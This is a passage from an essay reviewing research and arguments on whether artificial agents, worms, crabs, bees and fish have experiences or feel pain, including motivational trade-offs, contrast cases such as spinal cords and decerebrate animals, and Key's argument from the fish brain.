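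Engineers could defeat this procedure by building a machine to pass the tests. Passing would then be weak evidence of consciousness, just as fitting the known data is weak support for a hypothesis that someone has adjusted to fit them. The evidence would be stronger if engineers built a machine for some other purpose and then found that masking removed a cluster of its abilities all at once. But Mckilliam's imaginary creature shows the same pattern, so researchers would still have to look at how the machine processes masked stimuli.

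In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) put more weight on the mechanism than on any test. They are developing a program that has to meet three competing needs to "survive" in a simulated world. The agent cannot directly observe its simulated body or its surroundings, so it infers from limited signals which need is most urgent. It then chooses a plan and adjusts it according to how confident it is that the plan is working. Solms and colleagues believe that an animal or a person in this situation feels the most urgent need, and propose that changes in the agent's confidence are the physical basis of its feelings.

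The test they discuss relies on the tendency of animals, including zebrafish, to return to places where they have received drugs such as cocaine. Since cocaine meets no nutritional need, many scientists infer that the animals like how it makes them feel. In an informal poll at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, researchers on animal and artificial consciousness chose this as the most compelling single test. To test the agent in a similar way, an experimenter would give it signals that used to mean it was about to meet a need but no longer do. Solms and colleagues predict that the agent would keep returning to the place with these signals until the unmet need became strong enough to correct its mistake. They report no measurements to test this prediction.

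They also accept that passing the test would not show that the agent feels anything. An agent with no uncertainty or experience could pass because a faulty sensor registered cocaine as food. They care why their own agent would make the mistake. It acts on its own model of the world, which can be wrong, and events can be good or bad for its survival. They conclude that such an agent "may plausibly be said to feel something". They also think the test is unnecessary, because an agent with this mechanism might feel something whenever it moved away from the state it prefers.

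This conclusion assumes functionalism, the view that experience depends on what a system's states do, not on what the system is made of. Solms and colleagues acknowledge that some of their philosophical assumptions are controversial, that the poll does not show their test is the best, and that nobody can observe the agent's feelings directly. They say they hope only to provide a clue to how a physical theory could explain experience.

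Solms and colleagues' argument also relies on two senses of "subjective". The agent's beliefs are subjective in that they depend on its limited information and may be false, but so is a chess program's estimate of its chances of winning. It does not follow that there is something it is like to be the agent. Solms and colleagues contrast their agent with zombies that have no uncertainty. A harder case for them is a zombie that calculates its uncertainty in exactly the same way but does not feel it. Neither testing its behaviour nor inspecting its program could distinguish this zombie from a conscious agent.

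*From cacophony to hierarchy* proposes ranking evidence about a system by level of description. The five levels, from coarse to fine, are the system's behaviour, its computations, its internal causal structure, its organisation as an organism, and its interaction with its environment. Evidence at the finer levels counts for more because a system's detailed organisation largely determines what it computes and how it behaves, while many different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour.

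The paper applies this to illustrative cases. A person receives a probability of 1.00 and a thermostat 0.00, whichever level one considers most important. A fly scores highly because the evidence about it is mostly at the finer levels. For current large language models, the results range from less than 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how one interprets the evidence and which level one considers critical for consciousness. The paper warns against treating this range as an empirical estimate. Learning more about how these models work could narrow the disagreement over the evidence, but it would not show which level is critical. Reweighting the levels alone changes the more optimistic assessment by a factor of almost ten.

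## If worms weigh reward against harm, what does it show when crabs and bees do?

A very simple mechanism found in a worm has cast doubt on one of the best-known markers of pain in crabs and insects, the motivational trade-off. An animal makes such a trade-off when it balances conflicting motives, for instance by putting up with something unpleasant only if the reward is large enough. A person makes one when they will cross hot sand barefoot for a cold drink but not to throw away a wrapper.

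Like Shriver, Allen considered similarities between animals and people weak evidence of pain without a theory of why those similarities matter (*Animal Pain*, 2004). The physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed such a theory for trade-offs, in which pleasure and displeasure are a common currency that lets an animal compare things as different as cold and sweetness. If he was right, an animal that makes such trade-offs probably feels pleasure and displeasure.

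### Weighing motives or following a rule

Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, use "sentience" to mean the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. They first exclude trade-offs that the animal itself does not make. For example, chickadees in harsher climates appear to have better spatial memory but less flexible minds than other chickadees, because natural selection favoured one ability at the expense of the other, without any individual bird weighing the two.

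Fixed rules are hard to tell apart from decisions. Parasitoid wasps lay their eggs in caterpillars or aphids, and a wasp that has found a patch of these hosts must eventually leave to look for a better one. It could leave because it feels a growing urge to move on, but some species seem instead to follow an inherited rule, in which the chance of leaving depends on how many hosts the wasp has met in the patch. On average, the rule gives nearly the best result for the species in its usual surroundings, although the wasp does not represent the costs and benefits.

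Brown and Birch count a trade-off as motivational only if the animal represents the options and balances them at the time. Calling a behaviour a motivational trade-off therefore makes a claim about the mechanism behind it, and someone who has only watched the behaviour may be wrong about the mechanism.

### Rats, crabs and bees

Cabanac and his colleagues found that rats made fewer trips to food, and ate more on each one, when they had to cross a cold tunnel to reach it. In a later experiment, thirsty rats went through a tunnel to reach a drink sweetened with saccharin, and the experimenters varied both the temperature and the sweetness. Each small increase in warmth or sweetness made the rats drink a little more. The pattern was regular enough to predict how much a rat would drink at an untested combination of the two. Cabanac concluded that the cold felt bad, the sweetness felt good, and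 the rats carried on as long as the experience was good on balance.

The smooth pattern suggests that the rats were combining the two factors, since they did not simply stop caring about sweetness below a certain temperature. But a brain that combined the two without feeling either would produce the same pattern.

The biologist Robert Elwood used trade-offs to answer a different question, whether crustaceans respond to harm only by reflex. Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and rarely leave one unless they have another to move into. Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave crabs electric shocks to the abdomen inside their shells, gradually raising the voltage. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood, 2025) reports that crabs left a species of shell they like at 17.7 volts on average, and a species they like less at about 15. The crabs' first visible reaction was to withdraw or "shrug",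 and according to *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, the kind of shell did not affect the voltage at which this happened.

Elwood's argument depends on this contrast. A reflex should be the same whatever else the animal needs, so the shrug looks like a reflex and leaving the shell does not. Elwood and Appel (2009), in *Pain experience in hermit crabs?*, proposed that researchers may infer pain when an animal trades off its response to harm against its other needs. They also gave crabs ten shocks at a constant 8 volts. Few crabs left their shells, but more left poorer shells than better ones.

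*Trade-offs between predator avoidance and electric shock avoidance in hermit crabs* (2016) describes an experiment that made leaving the shell more dangerous by adding the smell of a predator to the water. With that smell, 41% of the crabs abandoned their shells, compared with 80% when the smell came from a harmless animal and 95% when there was no added smell. The smell affected how many crabs left, but not the shock voltage at which they left.

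Some effects outlasted the shocks. Shocked crabs that stayed in their shells approached a new shell sooner than unshocked crabs did, inspected it less and were more likely to move in. Another experiment found similar changes a day later. Shore crabs can also use their memory of a shock. In *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, crabs in a lit tank received a shock of 6 or 12 volts, or none, whenever they entered a dark shelter. Over twenty trials, the shocked crabs entered less and less often, especially those given 12 volts. Elwood adds that crabs entered more often when the light was brighter, so they were balancing the light against a shock they remembered.

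In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) tested 41 bees, one at a time, in an arena with four feeders. Two always contained a 40% sugar solution. The other two contained 10, 20, 30 or 40%, depending on the group. Pink squares marked one pair of feeders and yellow squares the other, and the experimenters swapped the colours between bees. Each bee first fed with all the feeders at room temperature. The experimenters then heated the two feeders that always contained the 40% solution to 55 °C.

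When all four feeders contained 40% sugar, the share of feeding at the heated pair fell from half to about 30%, so the bees disliked the heat. They went to the hot feeders more often when the cool ones contained a weaker sugar solution. Bees cannot tell how strong an unscented sugar solution is without tasting it, yet by the end they rarely landed on a feeder without feeding there. Gibbons and colleagues infer that the bees were choosing from memory, by colour or position. Ten bees showed the same pattern of choices in a follow-up with empty feeders.

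This is good evidence against the old view of insects as reflex machines, though the experiment was small. Heat's effect on how the bees responded to the alternatives was only just statistically significant (p = 0.039), and every bee had its unheated trials first. Gibbons and colleagues call the trade-off consistent with pain but not a formal proof of it.

### A worm with 302 neurons

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* also seems to weigh reward against harm. Experimenters placed a harmful barrier of copper ions or fructose between the worm and diacetyl, a chemical whose smell usually indicates food. The stronger the smell and the weaker the barrier, the more likely the worm is to cross. A worm that has not eaten for a few hours is more likely to cross than a well-fed one. Earlier contact with harmful chemicals or bacteria also affects whether it crosses.

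Biologists have mapped the worm's nervous system of 302 neurons, so they can explain how it weighs reward against harm. One pair of neurons, called AWA, detects diacetyl and favours moving forward. Another pair, ASH, detects fructose and favours turning back. Both pairs send signals to neurons further along, which in effect add up the signals for and against moving forward, and the worm moves accordingly. In some cases the decision needs only two sensory neurons and the one neuron they both connect to.

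Hunger changes the strength of these signals. In a well-fed worm, ASH and a neuron called RIM form a feedback loop that uses the chemical tyramine to strengthen the warning from ASH. Food deprivation suppresses the loop, which weakens the warning and makes the worm more likely to cross. Hunger also acts through other signals to make AWA more sensitive to the smell of food.

Brown and Birch do not think the small number of neurons settles whether the worm is conscious, because a single neuron can have complex internal machinery. But a simple circuit diagram is enough to explain the worm's trade-off, without reference to that machinery. They find no sign that the worm represents food as part of the outside world, or hunger as its own state. The diacetyl attracts it, the fructose repels it, and the stronger influence determines what it does.

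Suppose, with invented numbers, that an animal which centrally represents and compares its options has a 0.9 chance of showing a trade-off. Before the work on worms, a biologist might have given an animal without this ability a 0.1 chance, so a trade-off would have favoured central weighing by nine to one. If the work on worms leads her to raise the second figure to 0.6, the same trade-off favours central weighing by only three to two. The worm's circuit does not show how crabs or bees make their choices, but it gives her reason to think that animals can often show trade-offs without central weighing.

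One can avoid this conclusion by accepting that the worm feels something. Some researchers take its behaviour as possible evidence of pain. One team saw worms speed up and ignore food after an electric shock, and called the response "a form of emotion, akin to fear". Irvine (2020), in *Developing Valid Behavioural Indicators of Animal Pain*, assumes that the worm has no experience and contrasts it with animals that might. She admits that this may beg the question.

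Knowing the circuit is not a reason to deny experience either. Tracing every neural connection involved when a cook decides to keep hold of a hot dish would not show that the dish didn't hurt. The argument from the worm works only if the worm's circuit lacks something that matters for feeling. Brown and Birch suggest that the missing element is a representation of the world, much as Klein and Barron excluded the worm on the grounds that it has no sense of where things are. But some evidence suggests that worms can learn their way through a simple maze, so the worm may not be as clear a contrast as either argument requires.

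### Which trade-offs would be better evidence?

Brown and Birch conclude that researchers should keep the marker but ask how each animal makes its trade-off. They describe seven possible mechanisms, which the table below illustrates with a bee that lands on a hot feeder.

| Mechanism | Why the bee lands there | Does it feel anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious deliberation | It considers how the heat and the sugar feel, along with other information, and decides. | Yes |
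| Automatic affective competition | It feels, remembers or imagines both the heat and the sugar, and the stronger feeling wins. | Yes |
| Attention capture | The two compete before either becomes conscious, and it feels only the winner. | Yes |
| Affectively learned habit | Pleasure and pain on earlier visits trained it to land there. | Yes, while learning |
| Unconscious capture | An unfelt signal for sugar suppresses an unfelt signal for heat. | No |
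| Unconsciously learned habit | An unfelt reward signal on earlier visits trained it to land there. | No |
| Fixed decision rule | It follows an inherited rule. | No |

The bee experiment makes some of these unlikely. The bees could not have inherited a rule about whether pink or yellow marked the better sugar, because this differed from bee to bee. A direct contest between sensations like the worm's would not explain choices the bees made before touching the heat or tasting the sugar. But an unconsciously learned habit would explain the results well. If each visit raised or lowered a stored value for a colour, and the bee flew to the colour with the highest value, it would make the same choices whether or not it felt the sugar and heat.

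According to Brown and Birch, a trade-off is better evidence of sentience if the animal connects good and bad with a representation of things in its surroundings, and if it combines information from several senses or over time. It is also better evidence if the choice interacts with attention and memory, and if a fast central process takes over from slower ones as the harm intensifies. They think rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees have shown some of these features, and that nematodes have shown none. Hermit crabs, for example, assess a shell's size, weight, fit and colour by sight, touch or memory, and seem to weigh an electric shock against the shell's overall quality.

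These features would distinguish a crab from a worm, but they do not show that a crab feels anything, since a cleaning robot has some of them. Brown and Birch accept that plenty of unconscious processing in the human brain, such as the control of posture, integrates information, and that trade-offs are not strong evidence on their own.

Nobody knows whether species that make trade-offs also tend to show other markers, such as reversal learning. It is also unclear whether people need consciousness to make trade-offs. Researchers can mask a picture so that it affects people without their being aware of it, but they have no reliable way to do the same with pain, and they dispute whether unconscious pain is possible. Browning and Birch (2022), in *Animal sentience*, call better methods for distinguishing conscious from unconscious feeling a key priority.

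One human experiment suggests that part of a trade-off can happen unconsciously. Participants knew that squeezing a handgrip harder would win them more money, and they squeezed harder when a hidden image showed a large sum, even though they reported seeing no image. But they were presumably aware of the effort, and the experimenters had told them how the task worked.

In earlier work, Brown also questioned whether pain helps with trade-offs at all. Someone who has just stubbed a toe is in a poor state to compare options. Experiments have found that pain makes people worse at telling high tones from low ones, and more inclined to take risks and choose immediate rewards. This counts against Cabanac's idea that pain serves as a measure of how bad an option is in a calm comparison.

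Brown and Birch reply that pain may interfere with deliberate reasoning and still drive an older, quicker kind of choice, for example by turning a cold animal's attention away from food. That may be right, but then careful weighing and disrupted weighing might both count as evidence of pain, and almost any result would satisfy the marker. To avoid this, researchers would have to say beforehand which pattern they expect. For example, Brown and Birch propose that if remembered pain holds attention less than present pain, bees already on a hot feeder should need more sugar to stay than bees choosing from memory need to land there. They warn that even this prediction would not hold everywhere, because people sometimes accept more pain now to avoid dreading a smaller pain later.

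### What spinal cords and sleeping people can do

The worm is only one contrast case, and an arguable one. Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, compare fish with subjects that they presume to lack experience. These are plants and single-celled organisms, spinal cords cut off from the brain, decerebrate mammals and birds, and people who are asleep, anaesthetised or unaware of a stimulus. (A decerebrate animal has lost its cerebrum, including the cortex, and the structures just beneath the cerebrum.) Mason and Lavery regard any response found in these subjects as a "red herring" that should not count as evidence of sentience.

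The spinal cord can learn without the brain. After experimenters cut a rat's spinal cord, the part below the cut can still learn to keep a hind leg raised long enough to avoid shocks to the foot. Once it has learned this with one leg, it learns faster with the other. If a cat with a similar cut keeps hitting an obstacle as its hind leg swings forward, its spinal cord learns to bend the leg further. An isolated cord can also learn to associate a harmless cue with a shock. Irvine points out that one common definition describes pain as something that helps animals learn quickly to avoid harm and protect their injuries. She says that, on an uncharitable reading, activity in the spinal cord alone would satisfy this definition.

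Decerebrate rats cry out when something injures them, turn towards the injury, and lick or bite it. Decerebrate cats can slowly learn that one tone predicts a shock and another does not, and can then learn the reverse. The table below compares these results with evidence that researchers have offered for pain in fish.

| Evidence from fish | Similar results in subjects presumed to lack experience |
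|---|---|
| They avoid harm or tend a wound. | Decerebrate rats lick or bite an injury. |
| Painkillers weaken their response. | Morphine weakens tail withdrawal in decerebrate rats, and an anaesthetic makes mimosa leaves react less to a lit match. |
| Hunger changes their response to harm. | Decerebrate rats take more sugar solution when deprived of food. |
| They learn to avoid a place where they received a shock. | Spinal cords, decerebrate cats and sleeping people learn that a cue predicts something unpleasant. |
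| They learn to link events separated by a gap (trace conditioning). | Decerebrate guinea pigs and sleeping people do so too. |
| They redirect an escape movement to avoid a shock. | Spinal cords learn to keep a leg raised. |

All six kinds of evidence fail the screen. This weakens the case for trace conditioning, which had seemed a promising marker in people, although Mason and Lavery think that learning the length of the gap between the stimuli may still require awareness.

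Some trade-offs in fish also fail as evidence of feeling. *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* describes experiments in which fish weighed avoiding a shock against getting food or staying near a companion, and treats the results as signs of a decision in the brain. Mason and Lavery reply that hunger and company can change a fish's response to harm without the fish feeling anything. This argument is less convincing for trade-offs than for painkillers, because a decerebrate rat that drinks more when deprived of food has changed one response to meet one need, without weighing food against harm.

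Four kinds of evidence remain candidates for indicating conscious experience. The first is working memory, because people with blindsight can reach around an obstacle in their blind field but fail if they have to wait two seconds first. The second is learning an arbitrary action for a reward, as when Siamese fighting fish learn to swim through hoops or goldfish learn to press a lever, whereas spinal cords seem able only to modify movements they already make. The third is some form of self-report. Researchers trained rats to press a particular lever when a drug had made them anxious, and the rats later pressed the same lever after meeting a cat. Mason and Lavery would find similar results from fish highly persuasive. The fourth is higher-order abilities such as recognising oneself in a mirror, which a fish, the cleaner wrasse, can apparently do.

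Mason and Lavery do not claim that any of these proves sentience. Seeing consciously does not entail feeling pain, so a wrasse that recognises itself might still be unable to suffer. To make the mirror test relevant to pain, they suggest teaching a fish that one kind of mark on its body hurts and another does not, then checking whether it reacts differently to the two marks in the mirror.

Learning arbitrary actions is also uncertain evidence of conscious experience. In one experiment, people controlled the temperature of a surface touching their hand and thought they only had to keep it steady. The experimenters secretly rewarded or punished them with small temperature changes, and they learned to respond as the experimenters wanted even when they couldn't report those changes. If people can learn actions from rewards they don't notice, a goldfish need not feel pleasure to learn to press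 a lever.

### Do these subjects really lack experience?

The screen works only if the subjects have no experience, which is the kind of fact researchers struggle to establish about fish. Mason and Lavery acknowledge that they are making assumptions. Few people will object to the one about plants, but the others are less safe. For spinal cords, they point out that damage outside the brain does not impair consciousness in people. This shows that a person's own experience does not depend on the cord, but it leaves open whether a severed cord feels anything, since the cord could not report it. The sleeping or unaware people raise Phillips's worry about faint experiences, and Browning and Veit's worry about using unconscious processes to learn about beings that were never conscious.

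The assumption about decerebrate animals matters because they show nearly every response on the list. Someone who follows Merker in locating experience beneath the cortex can still accept it, since the operation also removes the hypothalamus and much of the basal ganglia, which are both part of Merker's proposed mechanism. The assumption does not extend to animals that have lost only the cortex, for which research guidelines require anaesthesia. These animals can also do more than decerebrate ones. In one experiment, rats without a cortex learned to climb onto a platform to escape from water, while decerebrate rats did not.

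The screen can also work when each assumption is quite doubtful. A response can occur without experience if even one of the subjects that produce it lacks experience. Spinal cords, decerebrate cats and sleeping people can all learn that a cue predicts something unpleasant. Suppose someone thinks each of them has only a 0.7 chance of lacking experience in the relevant sense. If these judgements are independent, the chance that all three have experience is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.03. A person who thinks all living tissue feels something will reject this calculation, because for her the three assumptions are either all true or all false. She would need another reason to doubt that fish feel pain, but she still could not use their learning as evidence that they do.

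However, a marker that fails the screen may still be evidence of experience. Mason and Lavery say that responses which fit a lack of awareness equally well have little or no value, however many of them an animal shows. This is true if the responses are just as likely without experience as with it, but finding a response in a spinal cord shows only that it sometimes occurs without experience. If all animals that feel pain tend their wounds, and half of those that feel nothing do too, seeing an animal tend a wound doubles the odds that it feels pain. Nobody knows the real proportions, so it is unclear how much evidence a failed marker provides, if any.

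The crab and bee experiments fall in between. Hermit crabs were still readier to change shells a day after the shocks, whereas decerebrate rats resume grooming as soon as the harmful stimulus stops. But the crabs may have learned to associate their shells with the shocks, and a spinal cord can learn to associate a cue with a shock. The bees likewise had to associate each colour with sugar and with heat, and a decerebrate pigeon can learn which light means that pecking will bring food. However, none of Mason and Lavery's examples is of a plant, spinal cord or decerebrate animal choosing between two places by balancing remembered harm against remembered food.

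This may be only because nobody has tried. Mason and Lavery find this surgery disturbing and would prefer not to see more of it. They suggest experiments with rewards that people cannot detect, and a version of the bee experiment might work this way. Participants would choose between a cool button and an uncomfortably hot one. After each press, a hidden image would show how much money it had earned. If participants learned to accept the heat only when the unseen sums were large enough, a bee could presumably learn to do the same without enjoying the sugar. Testing whether it could do so without feeling the heat would require hiding the discomfort too, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

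## If the mechanism is missing, is the experience missing too?

Human pain seems to depend on the neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain that mammals have and fish lack. If the human pain circuits are only sufficient for pain, fish might feel pain through some other mechanism. If they are necessary in every animal, fish feel no pain, however they behave. We can't tell which is true from evidence that a mechanism is sufficient in people, so anyone who denies that fish feel pain needs a further argument.

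### Key's argument from the fish brain

Brian Key, the neuroscientist who questioned Merker's evidence from children born without most of the cortex, gives such an argument, with three premises, in *Why fish do not feel pain* (2016).

1. In people, pain depends on circuits in the cortex that have certain features.
2. Any animal that feels pain must have circuits with these features, or counterparts that do the same work.
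3. Fish have neither.
4. So fish do not feel pain.

Key (2014) had already described the features in *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*. The human cortex contains about 200 areas with different functions. Some contain maps, in which neighbouring points on the skin activate neighbouring neurons. The neurons lie in layers, crossed by small columns of 80 to 100 neurons. Dense connections within and between areas allow signals to loop back and forth. Key thinks an animal needs all of this, or something equivalent, to tell sensations apart and combine them into a single experience.

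The pallium, the corresponding part of a fish's forebrain, has no layers. Visual signals spread diffusely across the region most like the neocortex instead of going to separate, mapped areas, and Key finds no evidence of the small repeated circuits. Some fish do have layers and column-like units in the midbrain and hindbrain, but he thinks these regions lack the necessary loops.

He also cites experiments that involved removing the forebrain. Goldfish without one still flee electric shocks, and another species dodged a net about as nimbly as intact fish. Many fish without a forebrain even learn to avoid a shock, though more slowly. Key concludes that circuits lower in the brain produce these reactions by reflex.

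The experiments show that fleeing is poor evidence of pain, but they reveal little about what an intact fish feels. Rats without a forebrain also lick an injured paw, yet Key does not conclude that intact rats feel nothing. He has more evidence about rats, since morphine injected into certain areas of their cortex weakens the reaction, while in 2014 nobody knew where morphine acts in a fish.

### What could make a human mechanism necessary everywhere?

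Most of the dispute is about step 2. Key supports it with the principle that structure determines function. All vertebrates use similar clusters of nerve endings at the front of the brain to smell, a layered structure in the midbrain to turn towards things they see, and rhythm-generating circuits in the spinal cord to move. So if fish felt pain, one might expect them to use structures like ours for that too.

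But these examples all come from vertebrates, which inherited the structures from a common ancestor. Elwood (2016), in *A single strand of argument with unfounded conclusion*, points out that many invertebrates see well with completely different eyes and nervous systems. Seth replies to Key that consciousness outside mammals, if it exists, may depend on different mechanisms. He adds that if fish can feel anything, they can probably feel pain.

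Pain might occur in brains that work in different ways, just as a clock can run on a spring or a battery. Philosophers call this possibility multiple realisation. In *No cortex, no cry* (2016), the psychologist Vladimir Dinets mocks Key's reasoning with parallel arguments, such as that crickets must be deaf because they have no ears like ours. The philosopher Riccardo Manzotti notes that birds need feathers to fly but bats do not.

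These comparisons show that step 2 needs more support than the human evidence gives it. They don't show that fish feel pain through some other mechanism, because we can't observe pain directly, as we can a bat's flight or a cricket's response to sound. Even Elwood's comparison is about the ability to see, and people with blindsight keep some of that ability without any experience they can report.

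A better reply would identify a mechanism that fish do have. Donald Broom, who studies animal welfare, claims that the brain areas controlling emotion and learning in fish differ anatomically from those in mammals but work in much the same way. In 2023, Zacks and Jablonka mapped the organisation of a global workspace onto the fish brain. If the fit is as good as Mckilliam suggests, and if that organisation is what matters for experience, fish could be conscious without a neocortex. Someone who thinks experience requires the cortex's particular circuits will reject the second condition.

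Key cannot dismiss such proposals just because the anatomy is different, since step 2 allows for counterparts. He already makes this allowance for birds. Their forebrain lacks the layers of a mammal's cortex, but Key cites research showing that separate regions act like layers and that column-like units operate across them. He concludes that birds have the machinery for experience.

To deny that fish have counterparts too, he has to explain how each feature contributes to pain. Some of his explanations are about efficiency. For instance, he suggests that layers help growing nerve fibres find the right neurons to connect with. That would explain why layers are useful in building a complicated brain, but not why an animal without them could not feel anything.

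Key also argues that the fish pallium can't separate signals finely enough to produce distinct feelings of heat, cold, pricking and cutting. But an animal without these distinctions might still have a cruder kind of pain, which would still be an experience. Seth expects fish pain, if it exists, to be different from ours and less differentiated. Even the neuroscientist Stuart Derbyshire, who is sceptical about fish pain, accepts that circuits beneath the cortex might give fish an immediate, raw "pain". He thinks the cortex is clearly necessary only for pain that a being explicitly knows it has, and a newborn might lack that kind of pain too.

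### Do different brains really do it differently?

In 2021 Key and the philosopher Deborah Brown argued that people invoke multiple realisation too easily. Whether two mechanisms count as different depends on how closely we look. "Flying" covers birds, rockets and tennis balls, which have little in common. But if flying means staying up by the lift from wings, the animals that do it share a basic wing design, with or without feathers.

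Brown and Key's best example is a pair of sea slugs, *Dendronotus* and *Melibe*, which both swim by bending from side to side. In *Dendronotus*, two pairs of neurons drive the rhythm. *Melibe* has the same two pairs, connected differently, and uses two more. A biologist who counted neurons or traced connections would call these different mechanisms, but in both animals, neurons on each side of the body inhibit those on the other, so one side relaxes while the other contracts. Every animal so far studied that moves with this kind of rhythm has this crossed inhibition, and experimenters can disrupt the rhythm by blocking the inhibition on one side.

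Brown and Key think that pain may also depend on a shared arrangement visible only at the right level of description. They propose that pain requires separate, interconnected brain modules that register a harmful stimulus's strength, type and location, how unpleasant it is, and how urgently the animal needs to act. Researchers could look for these modules anywhere in a fish's brain and would not need to find a cortex.

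This is a fairer test than asking whether fish have a neocortex, but people may not need all the modules either. The patient with damage to the somatosensory cortex found a stimulus clearly unpleasant but could say little else about it. This is only one case, and he may have had enough of the other modules left to feel pain. But it suggests that some of the modules add detail to pain and are not needed for an unpleasant feeling.

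Biologists could see that both sea slugs swim before they looked for what the slugs' circuits have in common. To find out in the same way what the brains of all animals that feel pain have in common, they would first have to know which animals feel pain, and they can't observe that directly in fish.

Brown and Key have a reason for not defining pain by its effects. Neuroscientists distinguish pain from nociception, the unfelt detection of harm that can still trigger a reflex. If whatever links harm to avoidance counted as pain, that distinction would disappear. But a defender of fish pain can accept the distinction and claim only that more than one mechanism might produce felt pain.

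### When failing to find something is evidence that it is absent

Several defenders of the view that fish feel pain reply to Key that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Brown and Key object that absence of evidence sometimes is evidence of absence. Someone who looks carefully along a bookshelf for her keys and doesn't see them can conclude that they aren't there. Similarly, Leverrier proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers rightly concluded that it did not exist after repeatedly failing to find it.

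It is reasonable to infer that something is absent because we haven't found it if the search was thorough and if it would probably have succeeded had the thing been there. Sober gives a case in which the second condition fails. If a storm is raging on Jupiter now, we would probably have no evidence of it yet, so our lack of evidence is no reason to think that Jupiter is calm.

Brown and Key apply the same reasoning to fish. Their argument is that if fish felt pain, a diligent search would find circuits that could produce it, and since a diligent search finds none, fish do not feel pain. Brown and Key claim only that the argument would be good if both premises were true.

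A calculation with invented numbers shows what the argument requires. Suppose that before anyone examines fish brains, the probability that fish feel pain is 0.5, and that if they don't, the probability that they have circuits like ours anyway is 0.05. Researchers then search for such circuits and find none.

| Chance that fish have the circuits, if they feel pain | Chance that the search finds the circuits, if fish have them | Probability of pain after the search finds nothing |
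|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.42 |

In the first row, if fish feel pain, the search has a probability of 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855, of finding the circuits and 0.145 of finding none. If fish feel no pain, the probability of finding none is about 0.95. Finding none is therefore about six and a half times as likely if fish feel no pain, and it lowers the probability of pain from 0.5 to 0.13.

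In the second row the search is poor, so failing to find the mechanism is only weak evidence that it is missing. Researchers can improve the search by studying more fish with better methods. There are about 30,000 species of fish, and Key acknowledges that he is extrapolating from studies of a few.

The third row represents someone who thinks an animal could easily feel pain without circuits like ours. For her, failing to find those circuits lowers the probability of pain only slightly, and the last row shows that even a perfect search would hardly change this. She disagrees with Key about the first column, and examining more fish brains would not resolve that disagreement.

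Brown and Key's first premise is plausible if it means that fish in pain would have some circuit that produces the pain. But researchers might see an unfamiliar circuit of this kind without recognising what it does, whereas the astronomers knew what a planet looks like through a telescope. If the premise means that fish in pain would have circuits resembling ours, researchers could recognise them, but then it assumes what defenders of fish pain deny.

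Brown and Key also offer a probabilistic version of their argument. If fish felt pain, the search would very probably succeed; it fails, so fish very probably feel no pain. This conclusion does not follow without an assumption about how probable fish pain was to begin with. Someone who started with a probability of 0.9 that fish feel pain and accepted the other numbers in the first row would end up at about 0.58. Different starting probabilities may help explain how scientists can reach opposite conclusions from essentially the same data, a question Striedter (2016) raises in *Lack of neocortex does not imply fish cannot feel pain*. He suspects that some of them hold strong prior beliefs.

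### Can any marker rule experience out?

The problem applies to every marker of consciousness, not only the cortex. In *Can a marker approach exclude?* (2025), the philosopher Jonah Branding argues that whether missing markers count against experience depends on how researchers chose the markers.

Some researchers take their markers from a theory of human consciousness. Branding compares them to someone who studies only corkscrews and decides that nothing can open a wine bottle without a screw. A guest with a device that forces the cork out by pumping in air could correct that mistake by opening a bottle. Researchers can't check for consciousness this directly, because they would need a general theory to know which unfamiliar creatures have it, and would need to know which creatures have it to develop that theory. Branding calls this the Distribution Catch-22. Researchers could still exclude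 some animals if they had grounds to reject multiple realisation, as Key does, or found a way around the circle.

Others, such as the philosopher Kristin Andrews, start from analogy. She begins with whatever makes us see other people as conscious, such as facial expressions. She then looks for other features that go along with these, such as a brain region, and uses them to identify other animals that may be conscious. This method could fail with animals that are unlike us, just as an algorithm trained only on yellow daffodils may not recognize a purple pansy as a flower. A fish has an unfamiliar body and little facial expression, so it starts at a disadvantage that may have nothing to do with what it feels.

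Tye thinks some discoveries can still undercut the conclusion that a being has experiences. If a man named Bob behaved normally all his life and turned out after death to have had no brain, Tye would doubt that Bob had been conscious. Birch asks how we could know which missing structures should raise this doubt. If human evidence showed us which ones matter, we would already know enough to rely on a theory instead.

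Ruling out consciousness looks more feasible when researchers choose markers based on what consciousness does. Birch hypothesizes that conscious perception makes possible a cluster of abilities, including rapid reversal learning. Careful tests can show that an animal lacks such abilities as well as that it has them. If consciousness has the same function in every animal, an animal that lacks them is probably not conscious.

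But consciousness may not have one function everywhere. Keratin forms scales and claws in reptiles, and someone who studied only reptiles would never guess that it also forms fur and hooves in mammals. Biologists know this because they can detect keratin directly, which nobody can do with experience. One could answer that experience always accompanies access (the availability of information for reasoning and action), so an animal without access has no experience. Defending that answer requires a theory, which this approach was supposed to avoid. Branding himself concludes that none of the three approaches can rule experience out.

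Even if the function-based approach could exclude some animals, it would not obviously exclude fish. They have passed some of the relevant tests, including trace conditioning, although these results are weak evidence under the screen that Mason and Lavery applied. In *Going beyond just-so stories*, Key (2016) complains that his critics treat complex behaviour as proof of consciousness. He may be right, but someone who thinks behaviour is too unreliable to show that fish are conscious cannot easily use missing behaviour to show that another animal is not conscious.

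If finding a marker would make experience more probable, failing to find it must make experience at least slightly less probable, because the initial probability is an average of the probabilities after each result, weighted by how likely each result is. On this calculation, the camp that Branding describes as holding that missing markers are not evidence either way cannot be quite right. But the two effects can be very unequal. In the third row of the table, finding the circuits would have raised the probability of pain from 0.5 to 0.86, whereas finding nothing lowered it only to 0.43. Someone who refuses to estimate the chance that a conscious fish would have the marker can avoid even this small change, but then she cannot say how much a positive result would raise the probability.

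### Would the same argument exclude mammals?

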